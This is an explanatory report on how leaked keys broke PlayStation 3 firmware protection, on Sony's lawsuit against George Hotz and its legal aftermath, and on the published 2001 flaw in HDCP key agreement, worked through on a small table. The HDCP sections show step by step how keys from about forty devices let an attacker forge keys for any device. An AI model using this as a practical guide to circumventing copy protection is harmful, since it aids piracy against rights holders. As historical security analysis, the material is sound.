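Sony could change metldr in consoles it had not yet built. GamesIndustry.biz reports that Sony released a revised model with a new metldr key and changes to the Cell processor that blocked some of the hackers' other methods. An October 2012 report on MajorGeeks, a software download site, lists the safer models as the slim consoles numbered CECH-30xx and above and the later Super Slim. These models apparently check a second signature on part of lv0, using a key that older models lack.

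The new hardware did not fix consoles already sold. Sony reported sales of over 41 million in a January 2011 court filing, and Morris (2026), in *PS3 Releases Surprise Console Update for March 2026*, gives a final total of about 87.4 million. At least 47 per cent of all PlayStation 3s therefore have the original metldr, which still accepts loaders signed with the leaked key. The true share must be higher, because Sony kept selling older models for some months after the leak.

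### The second loss: the lv0 keys

Sony had put the loaders inside lv0, so the security of all later firmware depended on the key that bootldr uses to decrypt lv0. That key, which the press called the lv0 key, also became public in October 2012.

The people who published the key called themselves the Three Musketeers, or the Three Tuskateers in some reports. They had found it earlier and meant to keep it to themselves. SiliconANGLE's *PlayStation 3 Low Level Decryption Codes Leaked, Console Hackers Descend* (2012) reports that they changed their minds when they learned that a Chinese group planned to sell modified firmware based on their discovery. GamesIndustry.biz adds that an associate with access to their work appears to have sold it. They preferred to give the key to everyone rather than let someone else profit from it. Within days, hackers had released at least two modified versions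 of the firmware that could run copied games.

Anyone with the key could decrypt lv0 on an ordinary PC and extract the loaders, which contained the keys for the rest of the firmware and for new games. According to PSDevWiki, Sony had also scrambled the contents of the loaders, but hackers had worked out how to reverse this. Kotaku Australia, citing Eurogamer, reported that hackers could then take parts of Sony's newest firmware, encrypt them again with the old 3.55 keys, and run the result on a modified console. Owners of consoles on 3.55 could now play new games without giving up unauthorised software.

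Sony could not fix the leak with another update. GamesIndustry.biz explains why with the example of a console bought in 2006 and never updated. Its owner could switch it on in October 2012 and install version 4.30, the latest at the time, so the console's 2006 bootldr had to be able to decrypt an lv0 written in 2012. The console could not read an lv0 encrypted with a different key, and hackers could read any lv0 that the console could.

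Hackers could open the files in any update Sony sent, including those containing a new PSN pass phrase or new keys for future games. GamesIndustry.biz notes that Sony could still make the keys harder to find by adding layers of encryption. This could delay each new break, but Sony would have to do it again after each one, and attackers would always have a complete copy of the files to work on.

GamesIndustry.biz stressed that the leak exposed decryption and not signing, which was true of the keys that updated consoles used to check games and new firmware. Consoles on 3.56 or later therefore still refused modified firmware from a USB stick. But hackers could now read lv0's signatures, which had the same repeated nonce, and calculate its signing key from them. According to MajorGeeks, a modified lv0 would run on an older console whatever firmware the owner had installed, provided that someone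 could write it to the flash memory. Nobody had found a flaw in recent firmware that would allow this from software, so writing it meant opening the console. On the later models, the second signature probably prevented a modified lv0 from running at all.

The state of a console in late 2012 therefore depended on its age and its firmware:

| Console | Modified firmware from a USB stick | Modified firmware written to the flash chips |
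|---|---|---|
| older model, 3.55 or earlier | yes | yes |
| older model, 3.56 or later | no | yes |
| CECH-30xx slim or Super Slim | no | probably not |

### PlayStation 3 firmware in 2026

Sony still updates the PlayStation 3 almost 20 years after its launch. It released version 4.93 on 18 March 2026, a year after 4.92, according to PlayStation LifeStyle's *PS3 Gets Surprise System Update 4.93 for March 2026* (2026). PlayStation's support page, *PS3 system software update*, lists 4.93 as the current version and describes the update only as one that "improves system performance".

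PlayStation LifeStyle interprets the yearly updates as a continuing effort against modified consoles. Video Games Chronicle's *The nearly 20-year-old PS3 just got another system update* also calls this likely, and reports that each version usually adds new protection that hackers have to break again. If so, hackers have since broken into the updated consoles that resisted attack in 2012. But Sony says the updates renew the encryption key that the console needs to play Blu-ray discs. That alone could explain a yearly release, and Sony has not said that version 4.93 contains any new protection.

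The division between older and newer models may have lasted better than the firmware did, because no update can remove the second signature check from a Super Slim. However, MajorGeeks called those models only "unlikely to be vulnerable" in 2012, and hackers have had 14 years since to look for another way in.

### Did the leak increase piracy?

The leak made piracy on the PlayStation 3 easier, but there is no good measure of how much it increased. Sony Computer Entertainment America told the Copyright Office that hacking "results in a significant increase in illegal copying" of games. It based this on its experience with earlier firmware, but the summary of its case includes no figure for the increase. Sony was also opposing a proposal to let owners legally bypass the protection on their consoles, so it had good reason to emphasise the damage.

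The Entertainment Software Association (2012), which represents the console makers and most large American publishers, opposed the same proposal. It argued that interest in pirated games had grown after Hotz published his work, and cited counts from the news site TorrentFreak of millions of game downloads a year. Those counts cover several platforms and do not separate PlayStation 3 games copied because of the leaked keys from games copied by other means. The association also pointed out that pirates copy PC games far more than console games, and that PCs have no comparable built-in protection. This is some evidence that console protection works in general, but it does not show how much piracy followed when Sony's failed, particularly as most PlayStation 3s soon had newer firmware.

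The Copyright Office rejected the proposal in October 2012. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the office found the opponents' evidence compelling. But the office had to decide whether a legal exemption would encourage future piracy, so it did not need to measure the effects the leak had already had. The Federal Register (2012) shows that the office completed its recommendation on 12 October, before news of the lv0 leak.

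Console sales do not appear to have collapsed after the keys became public. Sony's filings put total sales at over 41 million in January 2011 and over 60 million in February 2012. If both figures count worldwide sales up to roughly the date of filing, Sony sold about 19 million consoles in those 13 months, nearly twice the monthly rate of the first 50 months. But Sony cut the price in August 2011, and some people may have bought a console because they could run copied games on it, so strong hardware sales do not show that publishers were unharmed.

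Game sales would be a better guide, but they would also be hard to interpret. PSJailbreak had made copying possible in August 2010, four months before fail0verflow's talk. In April 2011 intruders broke into PSN's servers, and Sony took the network offline for several weeks. GamesIndustry.biz found little evidence that the earlier hacks had much to do with the break-in, but the break-in could have reduced sales in the same months. Isolating the effect of the keys would require comparing sales of similar games on consoles that could and could not run copies, and neither Sony nor the association offered such a comparison.

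GamesIndustry.biz guessed in 2012 that the revenue lost to piracy was probably limited, since most active consoles had newer firmware. It was more concerned about cheating. Copied games run from a hard disk, where a player can edit them, for instance changing a map to gain an advantage online. Sony could no longer be sure that a console connecting to PSN was unmodified, so the site expected developers to build their own checks into each game, as they had long done on the PC.

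## What did Sony's lawsuit against George Hotz achieve?

On 11 January 2011, nine days after Hotz published the metldr keys, Sony Computer Entertainment America sued him in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Sony's engineers were still preparing firmware 3.56. The company also listed as defendants two members of fail0verflow, Hector Martin Cantero and Sven Peter, and up to 100 people it had not yet identified, including the members known as bushing and segher. The same day, it asked for a temporary restraining order, initially against Hotz alone. A judge can impose this kind of short-term ban before hearing the full case.

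The suit ended in a settlement three months later, before any court had decided whether Hotz had broken the law or whether a California court had jurisdiction over him, since he lived in New Jersey.

### Section 1201: circumvention and trafficking

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, forbids people, with some exceptions, to break the locks that copyright owners put on their works. Ordinary copyright law already forbade copying a game without permission, but Section 1201 applies even to someone who breaks the lock and never makes a copy.

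The section bans circumvention and trafficking. Circumvention includes decrypting a protected work or disabling its protection without the owner's permission. Trafficking means offering or distributing a tool designed mainly for circumvention, even for free.

Sony accused Hotz of both. For the trafficking claim, Sony Computer Entertainment America relied on a test that the federal appeals court for the western states had set out a month earlier in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*. Under that test, the defendant must traffic in a technology, or part of one, that is designed mainly for, or has little commercial use apart from, circumventing a measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work.

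Sony addressed each of the six parts in turn. Hotz had posted the metldr keys, the modified firmware and the signing tools on his website, all of which were computer code or components of it. Sony argued that their only purpose was to bypass the console's protection. That protection controlled access to copyrighted games and to a set of programming tools that Sony builds into the firmware and every game. Under Sony's argument, a key counts as a circumvention device even though it is only a number.

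None of the six parts required Sony to show that Hotz had copied a game. Sony argued that it did not matter that some owners wanted only to run their own programs. It cited its 2006 case against Divineo, a seller of chips for modifying consoles. In that case, the same court held that customers' lawful uses do not excuse the supplier.

Critics compared the PS3 with the iPhone. In July 2010 the Library of Congress, which can grant exemptions from the ban on circumvention, had allowed owners to bypass the protection on their phones to run programs of their choice. Techdirt's *The PS3 Hack Injunction Shows The Problems Of Judges Who Don't Understand* (2011) argued that it made no sense to treat a console differently because it was slightly larger and stayed at home. The comparison helps against the circumvention claim but much less against the trafficking claim, because the Library cannot exempt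 people who distribute tools. Even with an exemption for consoles, Hotz could still have been liable for publishing his tools.

### Breaking into one's own console

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, mainly to target people who break into other people's computers. It forbids accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Sony argued that a PlayStation 3 was a protected computer because people use it across state borders, over the internet. The law does not require the computer to belong to somebody else.

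Sony argued that Hotz's access was unauthorised because the PlayStation Network user agreement prohibits users from circumventing the console's security. Several courts had by then accepted that breaking a website's terms of use could make access unauthorised. Sony applied the same reasoning to a console in Hotz's own home and based six separate claims on that reasoning.

| What the law forbids | How Sony applied it |
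|---|---|
| obtaining information from a computer without authorisation | the hackers got into protected levels of the console and took the keys |
| unauthorised access with intent to defraud, to obtain something of value | the keys were valuable, and "fraud" here means any wrongdoing |
| sending code that intentionally damages a computer | the hackers published Sony's code and keys online |
| causing damage through unauthorised access | they made the console less secure and would cost Sony game sales |
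| trafficking in passwords | the keys worked as a password to the most secure areas |
| extortion | Hotz wrote "if you want your next console to be secure, get in touch with me" |

The extortion claim looks the weakest. Sony said the thing of value Hotz wanted was a job, but he had published the keys in the same post, so he was not offering to keep them secret in exchange for one.

Hotz's lawyer, Kellar, objected in *Defendant's Supplemental Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion* that Sony was accusing his client of "exceeding access" to a console he had lawfully bought, and even of trespassing on it. Sony had also sold huge numbers of televisions, computers and music players. Kellar argued that if Sony was right, it could bring any owner in New Jersey, Germany or China before a Californian court for using one in a way the company had not authorised.

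### Hotz's defence

Most of the defence concerned jurisdiction. An American court can hear a claim against a defendant from another state only if he did business in the court's state or aimed his conduct at it, the claim arises from that business or conduct, and it is reasonable to make him defend himself there.

Sony cited several connections between Hotz and California. He had a PayPal account, and PayPal is in San Jose. He had posted a video on YouTube and discussed his work on Twitter, both Californian companies. He had also interned at Google in California, although Kellar pointed out that the internship ended in 2008. Above all, the PlayStation Network agreement required users to settle disputes in California.

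Hotz swore that he had no PlayStation Network account and had never accepted the agreement. Sony produced a screenshot of an account named "Geo1Hotz", but its holder had given an address in Rhode Island and a birth year of 1995, and Hotz was 21. Sony conceded that users could enter any details they liked. Kellar replied that people had presumably registered under Barack Obama's name too. He also challenged Sony's claim that Hotz must have accepted the terms when he updated his console. Anyone could download firmware 3.55 from Sony's website, and the only agreement shown during installation was with a different Sony company and did not mention California.

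This other company, Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. in Tokyo, became important on 2 February, when Hotz asked the court to dismiss the case. Kellar (2011) argued in *Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Personal Jurisdiction and Improper Venue* that the Tokyo company made the PlayStation 3 and that the American company suing Hotz did not even claim to have developed the protection he had broken. On this argument, if Hotz had targeted anyone, it was the company in Japan.

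Kellar also quoted the end of the message, which Sony had left out when it presented the message as extortion. Hotz had written "get in touch with me. any of you 3", which Kellar took to mean Nintendo, Microsoft and Sony. An open offer to three manufacturers looks more like a request for work than a threat to one of them.

One of the cases Kellar cited, *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), closely resembled Hotz's. A student outside California had helped put a DVD decryption program online, and California's supreme court held that he could not be sued there merely because he knew it would harm the film industry. Kellar wrote that Sony could have avoided the dispute over jurisdiction by suing in New Jersey.

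Hotz said less about the merits. Levytam (2011), in *Geohot Files Opposition to Sony Restraining Order*, reprinted the introduction to his first reply, in which Kellar described the suit as an attempt to frighten anyone who used Sony's hardware in ways the company disliked. Kellar also denied that Hotz was associated with fail0verflow or had produced any device that facilitated piracy. The first denial is compatible with the facts, because a person can learn from a public talk without belonging to the group that gave it. The second is harder to accept, because Hotz had told the BBC he hated that his work enabled piracy.

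In American courts, a defendant does not have to answer the accusations in detail until the court rules on a motion like the one Hotz filed. The court never ruled on his motion, so he never had to set out a full defence.

### The order to retrieve the code

Judge Susan Illston at first doubted that she had jurisdiction. If a PayPal account were enough, she told Sony's lawyer, "the entire universe is subject to my jurisdiction", as The Register (2011) reported on 14 January. But on 27 January she granted the restraining order. *Sony Wins TRO, Impoundment* (Webster, 2011) reports her finding that Hotz had "purposefully directed his activities at the forum state", meaning California. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal traces this reasoning to an earlier case about out-of-state defendants, *Schwarzenegger v. Fred Martin Motor Co.* The finding was provisional because she had yet to rule on a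 motion to dismiss.

She also found "substantial evidence" that Hotz had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to GameWatcher's *Judge issues restraining order on Geohot* (2011). GameSpot's *Sony gets impound order for PS3 hacker's computers* reports that the order also covered Sony's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that she had signed Sony's draft with few changes. Her explanation, as GameWatcher quotes it, mentions only the copyright statute, so it is unclear how closely she considered the idea that Hotz broke into his own console.

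Hotz had to stop distributing the keys and tools and remove the information from his website. He also had ten business days to hand over every computer and storage device that held any of it. According to The Escapist, Sony also demanded in its draft that he "retrieve" any circumvention devices, and any information about them, that he had already passed to the other defendants or third parties.

By then the files had been on the public internet for weeks. Hotz had warned the court about this in his January filing, writing "That cat is not going back in the bag", as International Business Times' *PS3 Hacker Fights Sony Court Order* reported. To obtain the order, Sony had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. It argued, much as Hotz had, that once consumers had the tools, its loss of control was "permanent and irreparable", but it also argued that every additional person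 who obtained them added to the loss. On that view, an order could still limit the loss by slowing the tools' spread, even though it could not undo what had already happened.

The duty to retrieve the code from its recipients lasted two weeks. At a hearing on 10 February, Illston withdrew it and apologised, saying that the order "kind of got away from me". Techdirt's *Judge Admits She Was Wrong To Order Playstation Jailbreaker To 'Retrieve' Code* quotes a press report in which she explained, "It's information. It can't be retrieved."

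Illston also narrowed the seizure of Hotz's equipment. Kellar had complained that his client was to surrender terabytes of data over less than 100 kilobytes of code. On 14 February, she signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2011), which let Hotz keep his PlayStation 3 consoles. He still had to deliver his computers and drives, but Sony was only to separate out or remove the material about the hack and then promptly return the equipment. A forensic firm took on the work of finding the relevant files, copying them as evidence and deleting them from Hotz's drives.

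With these changes, the restraining order became a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case ended. The later settlement dated the injunction 28 February, probably because the court entered the formal text that day.

### Copies of the key

The court could order Hotz to delete files from his own drives, but the injunction did not cover strangers who already had copies. The court's orders applied only to Hotz and to anyone who knew of them and was acting with him. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put a copy of Hotz's material on his university web pages. He had done something similar a decade earlier with the program that decrypted DVDs, as part of a campaign to have computer code treated as speech. Because Touretzky was acting on his own, Sony would have had to sue him separately, and then sue the next person who posted a copy.

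Sony accidentally helped to spread the metldr key while it was asking a court to treat that key as an illegal device. In February 2011, a Twitter user sent the key to the account of Kevin Butler, a fictional executive in Sony's advertisements, and whoever ran the account reportedly reposted it to tens of thousands of followers. The reply included a joke about the game Battleship, which suggests that the writer mistook the key for a list of coordinates. The post soon disappeared.

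The suit failed to remove the key from circulation. It took the files off the best-known site, which may have inconvenienced some people for a while. But a file of under 100 kilobytes is small enough to email, and by late January anyone who wanted to could supply copies. JOLT Digest's *Sony Computer Entm't Am. v. Hotz* cites a similar criticism from PC World, which expected the final judgment to have limited effect because other sites already carried the information.

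### The subpoenas and the Anonymous attacks

The dispute over jurisdiction also affected people who had only looked at Hotz's website. Illston let a magistrate judge, Joseph Spero, decide what evidence Sony could collect about Hotz's links to California. In March he allowed Sony to demand records from the company that hosted the site, including visitors' IP addresses. An IP address identifies an internet connection and often its rough location, so Sony could use the records to show how many people had obtained the files and how many of them were in California. Sony also subpoenaed Google, YouTube and Twitter, as well as PayPal for records of payments to Hotz.

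The demand for visitors' addresses drew criticism because some visitors had only read about the hack. It also gave Hotz's supporters their own grievance against Sony. In early April, Anonymous, a loose network of online activists, attacked Sony's servers in protest at the lawsuit and called for a boycott of Sony's shops on 16 April.

JOLT Digest suggested a settlement might be the best remedy for the damage to Sony's image. The attacks cannot explain why Sony settled, because Sony and Hotz had already reached their agreement on 31 March but had not yet announced it. Nobody has established a link between the lawsuit and the PlayStation Network break-in later in April.

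### What Hotz agreed to

The parties filed the settlement on 11 April as a judgment to which both had consented. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (2011) contains no admission. It records Sony's accusations and the statement that "Hotz denies these allegations". Each side paid its own costs, and the judgment does not order Hotz to pay damages for anything he had already done. The settlement agreement itself was confidential, so it may have contained other terms.

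In return Hotz accepted a permanent ban that went far beyond the PlayStation 3. It covers every product or service that carries the Sony, PlayStation or PlayStation Network name, and so includes televisions, cameras and phones. He may not:

- bypass the security of any of these products, or help others to do so;
- distribute the keys, the modified firmware, the signing tools or anything similar;
- post confidential information about a Sony product;
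- reverse engineer a product if its licence forbids this, even if he has never accepted the licence;
- knowingly link to a website that is mainly devoted to circumventing Sony's security.

Sony can claim $10,000 from Hotz for each violation. When he distributes software, each download counts as a separate violation, up to a cap of $250,000, which 25 downloads would reach. Sony may instead try to prove its actual losses, so the cap does not limit what Hotz could owe.

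The judgment also settled, for the future, the two points Hotz had contested most. He had to obey Sony's terms, which he had said did not apply to him, whether or not he accepted them, unless Congress or a court found a term unlawful in a case involving Sony. He also agreed that Sony could enforce the judgment in California, although he had argued that courts there had no jurisdiction over him. If he wanted to sue Sony, he would generally have to do so in New Jersey or whichever state he was then living in.

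The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the ban was too broad. According to JOLT Digest, it said that the terms would stop Hotz from sharing information he had obtained legally, and that Sony's definition of a circumvention device was broad enough to include his original research.

If Sony wanted to stop Hotz, the suit succeeded. But he had published the keys, the firmware and the tools before Sony sued, and other hackers no longer needed him. Sony obtained a promise about his future work, which might have been valuable given his record with the iPhone and the PlayStation 3.

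### fail0verflow and other hackers

The judgment ended the case without an order against any member of fail0verflow, so the people whose method Hotz had used were under no new restriction. In January, Kellar had described Hotz as the only defendant Sony could locate. Sony believed that others lived in Spain, Hungary and the Netherlands. It thought that bushing lived in California but, according to Kellar, had neither identified him nor served him with papers.

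Some evidence suggests the suit deterred others. Mathieu Hervais gave it as his reason for keeping his firmware 3.56 bug to himself. If his claim was genuine, the suit may have kept updated consoles secure for longer, though it did not undo the leak of the key. Fear of legal action had also led fail0verflow to withhold the keys before Sony sued anyone.

Both examples involve people who worked under their own names or well-known pseudonyms. The makers of the TrueBlue dongle began selling it in 2011, after the judgment against Hotz had shown what Sony might do. The people who published the lv0 key in October 2012 did so anonymously, under a group name. Sony's suit gave hackers a reason to stay anonymous or keep quiet about what they found, and a company learns less from a hacker who keeps quiet than from one who presents his method at a conference. The suit's overall deterrent effect is uncertain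 because nobody can count the releases that never happened. The suit probably delayed some attacks, but it did not prevent the most damaging one that followed.

### What the case left to later courts

Sony's lawsuit did not set a precedent. Illston's findings in January were early judgments about who was likely to win, made before Hotz had argued the merits. The final judgment rests on the parties' consent, so it binds them but settles no question of law for anyone else. Even if Sony had won at trial, other judges could have found the district court's decision persuasive but would not have had to follow it.

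Sony could bring much the same trafficking claim today, but its computer fraud theory has become harder to defend since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. His department's rules forbade this, but he was entitled to use the database for his work. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under its ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or folders. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not count.

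This weakens Sony's argument that breaking a user agreement is enough by itself. The court also wrote that "damage" and "loss" in the statute refer to technological harm, such as corrupted files. Lost game sales do not fit that description well.

Still, *Van Buren* does not clearly rule out Sony's claim. The keys were in the locked memory of an isolated core, and Sony had never given owners access to that memory, so in the court's terms that gate was down. The court expressly left open whether only technical barriers can restrict access or whether contracts can too. It also had no reason to consider who may restrict access to part of a computer that someone has bought and taken home. Kellar raised that question in January 2011, and the settlement left it unanswered.

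## How does HDCP let two devices agree on a key, and what was its known weakness?

HDCP's weakness was in its key agreement method itself, whereas Sony had used a sound signature method carelessly. Several cryptographers described the HDCP weakness in 2001, nine years before the master key became public.

A player removes a disc's own encryption before sending the film over a DVI or HDMI cable to the screen. Without HDCP, anyone could attach a recorder to the cable and make a perfect digital copy. HDCP mainly guards against the person who owns both devices. Irwin (2001) pointed out in *Four Simple Cryptographic Attacks on HDCP* that this is an unusual task for encryption, because the viewer may see the message but not keep it. The player therefore also has to check that the device at the other end is a licensed screen and not a recorder.

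### Why two strangers need a common key

A new television and an old player have had no contact before someone connects them. They need a key that both can calculate but that nobody tapping the cable can. They also have to agree on it without a server, since many players and televisions of the time had no internet connection. The method has to work between devices from different makers, and the owner should not have to do anything. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, gave these last two requirements as the reason Intel chose its scheme.

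Intel designed each HDCP device to store only forty secret numbers of 56 bits each, or 280 bytes in total. If every device had shared the same key, extracting it from one television would have exposed them all. With a separate key for every pair of devices, each one would have needed a key for every possible partner. HDCP has about 138 billion possible device numbers, so at 7 bytes per key the list would fill almost a terabyte.

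HDCP devices agree on a key using a form of a scheme that Rolf Blom published in the early 1980s. A central authority uses a secret table to calculate a short private key for each user. Any two users can then calculate the same key by combining their own private key with the other's public number. Blom saw from the start that users could break the scheme by pooling their private keys, and he tried to maximize the number of users who would have to do so for a given key length.

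In HDCP, the authority is Digital Content Protection LLC, which licenses the scheme. Its secret table is the master key. A device's public number is its key selection vector (KSV), which has forty binary digits, twenty ones and twenty zeroes.

### The handshake on a small table

A table with four rows and four columns is enough to show how the scheme works, though HDCP's real table has forty of each. In the small version, a KSV has four digits, two of them ones, and all sums are modulo 16, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 16.

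| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 15 |

According to *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024), the licensor makes the keys for a player, or source, by adding the rows of the table that the player's KSV selects. For a screen, or sink, it adds columns instead.

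Suppose a player has the KSV 1010, which selects rows 1 and 3. Adding those rows gives 11, 18, 7 and 25, which reduce modulo 16 to the player's private key, (11, 2, 7, 9). A screen with the KSV 0101 gets the sum of columns 2 and 4, which is (3, 6, 8, 15).

When the owner connects the devices, they exchange KSVs. Using the screen's KSV, the player selects the second and fourth numbers of its own key and adds them, getting 2 + 9 = 11. Using the player's KSV, the screen selects the first and third numbers of its key and adds them, getting 3 + 8 = 11. Both now have the number 11, which neither has sent over the cable.

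The totals match because both devices have added the same four table entries, where rows 1 and 3 cross columns 2 and 4. Those entries, 7, 12, 11 and 13, add up to 43, which leaves 11 after modular reduction. Someone tapping the cable sees both KSVs but has no private key to apply them to. In the real system, each total covers 400 entries, and the sums are modulo 2^56.

The rest of the handshake confirms that the totals match. According to *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), a draft specification from Digital Content Protection LLC, the player sends a fresh pseudo-random number along with its KSV. Each device runs this number and its total through HDCP's cipher, which produces a session key and a 16-bit check value. The screen sends back its check value, and if it matches the player's, the player starts to encrypt the video. The player checks again about every two seconds.

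### Three opened players give the key of a fourth

The same table shows what goes wrong. Suppose an attacker has opened three players and copied their private keys:

| Player's KSV | Private key |
|---|---|
| 1010 | (11, 2, 7, 9) |
| 0101 | (15, 2, 7, 3) |
| 1100 | (8, 9, 10, 0) |

The player 0101 has a different key from the screen 0101 because its key comes from rows instead of columns.

The attacker adds the first two KSVs digit by digit and subtracts the third. The result is 0011, a valid KSV that belongs to none of the three players. He then does the same with the private keys. The first number is 11 + 15 − 8 = 18, which is 2 modulo 16, and the whole key is (2, 11, 4, 12). Adding rows 3 and 4 of the secret table gives the same key. The attacker has calculated it without seeing the table or a player with that KSV.

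The screen from the earlier example accepts the forgery. Its KSV selects 11 and 12 from the forged key, and the forged KSV selects 8 and 15 from the screen's key. Both pairs add up to 23, which reduces to 7 under the example's modulus.

The attack works because a private key is only a sum of rows. If adding and subtracting some KSVs produces a new one, the same operations on their private keys produce the new one's private key. The small system has six valid KSVs, and the attacker now has the keys for four of them. If he extracts the key from a player with either of the remaining two, he can calculate the key for the other.

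### How many devices does an attacker need?

In the real system, about forty devices are enough to calculate the private key for every valid KSV, provided their KSVs can produce all the others by addition and subtraction, with repeats allowed. Some sets of forty fail because one KSV can already be produced from the rest. Crosby and colleagues estimated the odds that a set would work by generating 10,000 random sets of each size.

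| Devices with random KSVs | Chance that they include a suitable forty |
|---|---|
| 40 | 29.5% |
| 42 | 77.3% |
| 44 | 94.0% |
| 46 | 98.2% |
| 48 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

A screen sends its KSV to any player that requests it, so an attacker can choose forty suitable screens first and open only those, instead of opening fifty. With their private keys, an ordinary desktop computer can finish the calculation in seconds.

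Intel had not published how the licensor generated private keys, but Crosby and colleagues showed that keeping the method secret could not protect HDCP. If any two devices reach the same total by selecting and adding numbers in this way, a 40 by 40 table can represent the whole system, and an attacker can recover a table that works equally well.

An attacker also did not have to open any hardware. Crosby and colleagues suggested taking the keys from forty video programs or buying them. A licensed manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, or $64 for every forty sets. The price later fell, and Digital Content Protection LLC's *How is HDCP implemented?* lists 10,000 keys for this version of HDCP at $2,000.

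A buyer had to be a licensed company, and one that published its keys would have risked being caught. In 2006, a reader of Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* objected that the licensor would demand contracts and confidentiality agreements. Another replied that an insider could use the genuine keys to calculate forty new ones and leak those instead. The new keys would work equally well, and the licensor would have no record linking them to a buyer.

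### Revocation lists

Intel expected some devices to leak their keys. If one did, the licensor could put its KSV on a revocation list, and players would not send it protected video. According to Crosby and colleagues, the licence also allowed the licensor to list a device at the request of the US National Security Agency. Only players check the list, so a repeater, such as a home cinema amplifier, has to report the KSVs of all the devices behind it to the player.

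Revocation lists reach players along with films and programmes. The American television standards body ATSC published *System Renewability Message Transport* (2007), a standard for sending the lists in broadcasts. Intel's patent by Devanand (2013), *methods for checking if a receiver is on a revocation list*, deals with lists that come on DVDs. A player used only with old discs may therefore never receive a recent list. On a Linux PC, other software has to supply the list to the display driver as a file, according to notes in the driver's code by Ramalingam C, an Intel programmer.

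The licensor signs each list with its own signing key, and players check the signature with the matching verification key. Opening forty televisions does not reveal the signing key, so the attacker can't forge a list, but the attack doesn't require forging one.

Revocation works well against a single leaked key. If a pirate builds a recorder with the key from one opened television, the licensor lists that KSV and updated players reject the recorder. But a pirate who has keys from forty suitable devices can give each recorder an unused KSV. The licensor can revoke it only after finding the recorder, and by then the pirate can have switched to another of the 138 billion valid KSVs. A list of all of them, at five bytes each, would take up nearly 700 gigabytes and would also block every genuine screen.

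The pirate could also copy the KSV of a stranger's television, since he can calculate the matching private key. To block the recorder, the licensor would have to block the stranger's television too.

Crosby and colleagues considered whether the licensor could prevent forgery by signing every genuine KSV, so that players would reject invented ones. They concluded that this would accomplish "very little", because an attacker could still copy a real screen's KSV and signature, or calculate its private key and decrypt the video sent to it. They told a workshop in November 2001 that longer keys would not remove the flaw either. With eighty numbers in each key instead of forty, an attacker would need about eighty devices.

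### Who found the flaw in 2001

Scott Crosby of Carnegie Mellon University circulated the attack on 9 May 2001. In *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (Crosby, 2001), he explained how to calculate the private key for any KSV using keys from forty suitable devices, and warned that revocation would not work as Intel seemed to expect. He acknowledged that he might have made a mistake, but his analysis was correct. Ian Goldberg, Robert Johnson, Dawn Song and David Wagner had found the same flaw independently, and the five published the full analysis together that November.

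Keith Irwin published a similar result that summer, using a method that did not require opening a device. He proposed recording a few seconds of encrypted video and having computers try the 2^56 possible totals until one decrypted it. That would reveal the total shared by one player and one screen. Repeating this for the same player with forty suitable screens would give an attacker forty equations for the forty numbers in the player's key.

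On the small table, suppose the attacker wants the key of player 0011 and has found the totals it shares with four screens. The screens' KSVs show which of the player's numbers, x1 to x4, went into each total:

x1 + x2 = 13

x1 + x3 = 6

x2 + x4 = 7

x1 + x4 = 14

Adding the first and last equations and subtracting the third leaves 2 × x1 = 20, which is 4 modulo 16. So x1 is either 2 or 10, because doubling either gives 4. Choosing 2 gives the real key, (2, 11, 4, 12), and choosing 10 gives (10, 3, 12, 4). Irwin treated this ambiguity as lost information and expected the attacker to try the remaining possibilities, typically 16 for the first device. But in the small example both keys work with every screen. Each number differs by 8 between the two keys, and every KSV selects two numbers, so the total is unchanged modulo 16. Crosby and colleagues proved that this holds in the real system too,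 provided the attacker starts with a suitable set.

Irwin's attack was slow. He estimated that breaking the whole system would take 1,600 of these searches, but expected this to be feasible within a few years. He also estimated that an attacker would need about 73 random devices to find a suitable forty, far more than Crosby and colleagues estimated. Their figure is more plausible, because a random KSV is seldom a linear combination of those already collected until the set is nearly complete. Both numbers are tiny for a system meant for millions of devices, and Irwin called the revocation list "virtually useless".

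Irwin's attacker needs only the signals on the cable. This undercuts a JVC product specialist's claim, reported in *Dutch crypto whiz broke dig-vid scheme* (McCullagh, 2001), that nobody could break HDCP because only high-definition television sets would contain the decoder. In any case, the owner of a television can open the set.

### Niels Ferguson's unpublished paper

In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told a hacker conference in the Netherlands that he too had broken HDCP. He wrote in *Censorship in action* (Ferguson, 2001) that an experienced computer specialist could recover the master key in about two weeks with four computers and fifty HDCP screens, but he did not explain how. He cannot have used Irwin's search, because each computer would have had to test about 15 billion values a second to complete even one search in that time, far more than a PC of 2001 could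 manage. He must have had a faster method or planned to extract the keys from the screens.

Ferguson kept the paper to himself because an American lawyer had told him that publishing it could lead to prosecution or a lawsuit under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that Sony later used against Hotz. Ferguson often travelled to the United States, and said that the legal fees alone would bankrupt him. The danger seemed plausible because the music industry had recently threatened Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, over a paper on copy protection, and in July American police had arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov over software he wrote in Russia. Intel had not threatened Ferguson. He told IT World Canada (2001) that the company had been "very friendly" and that he would have liked to send it the paper, but he didn't know what the legal consequences would be.

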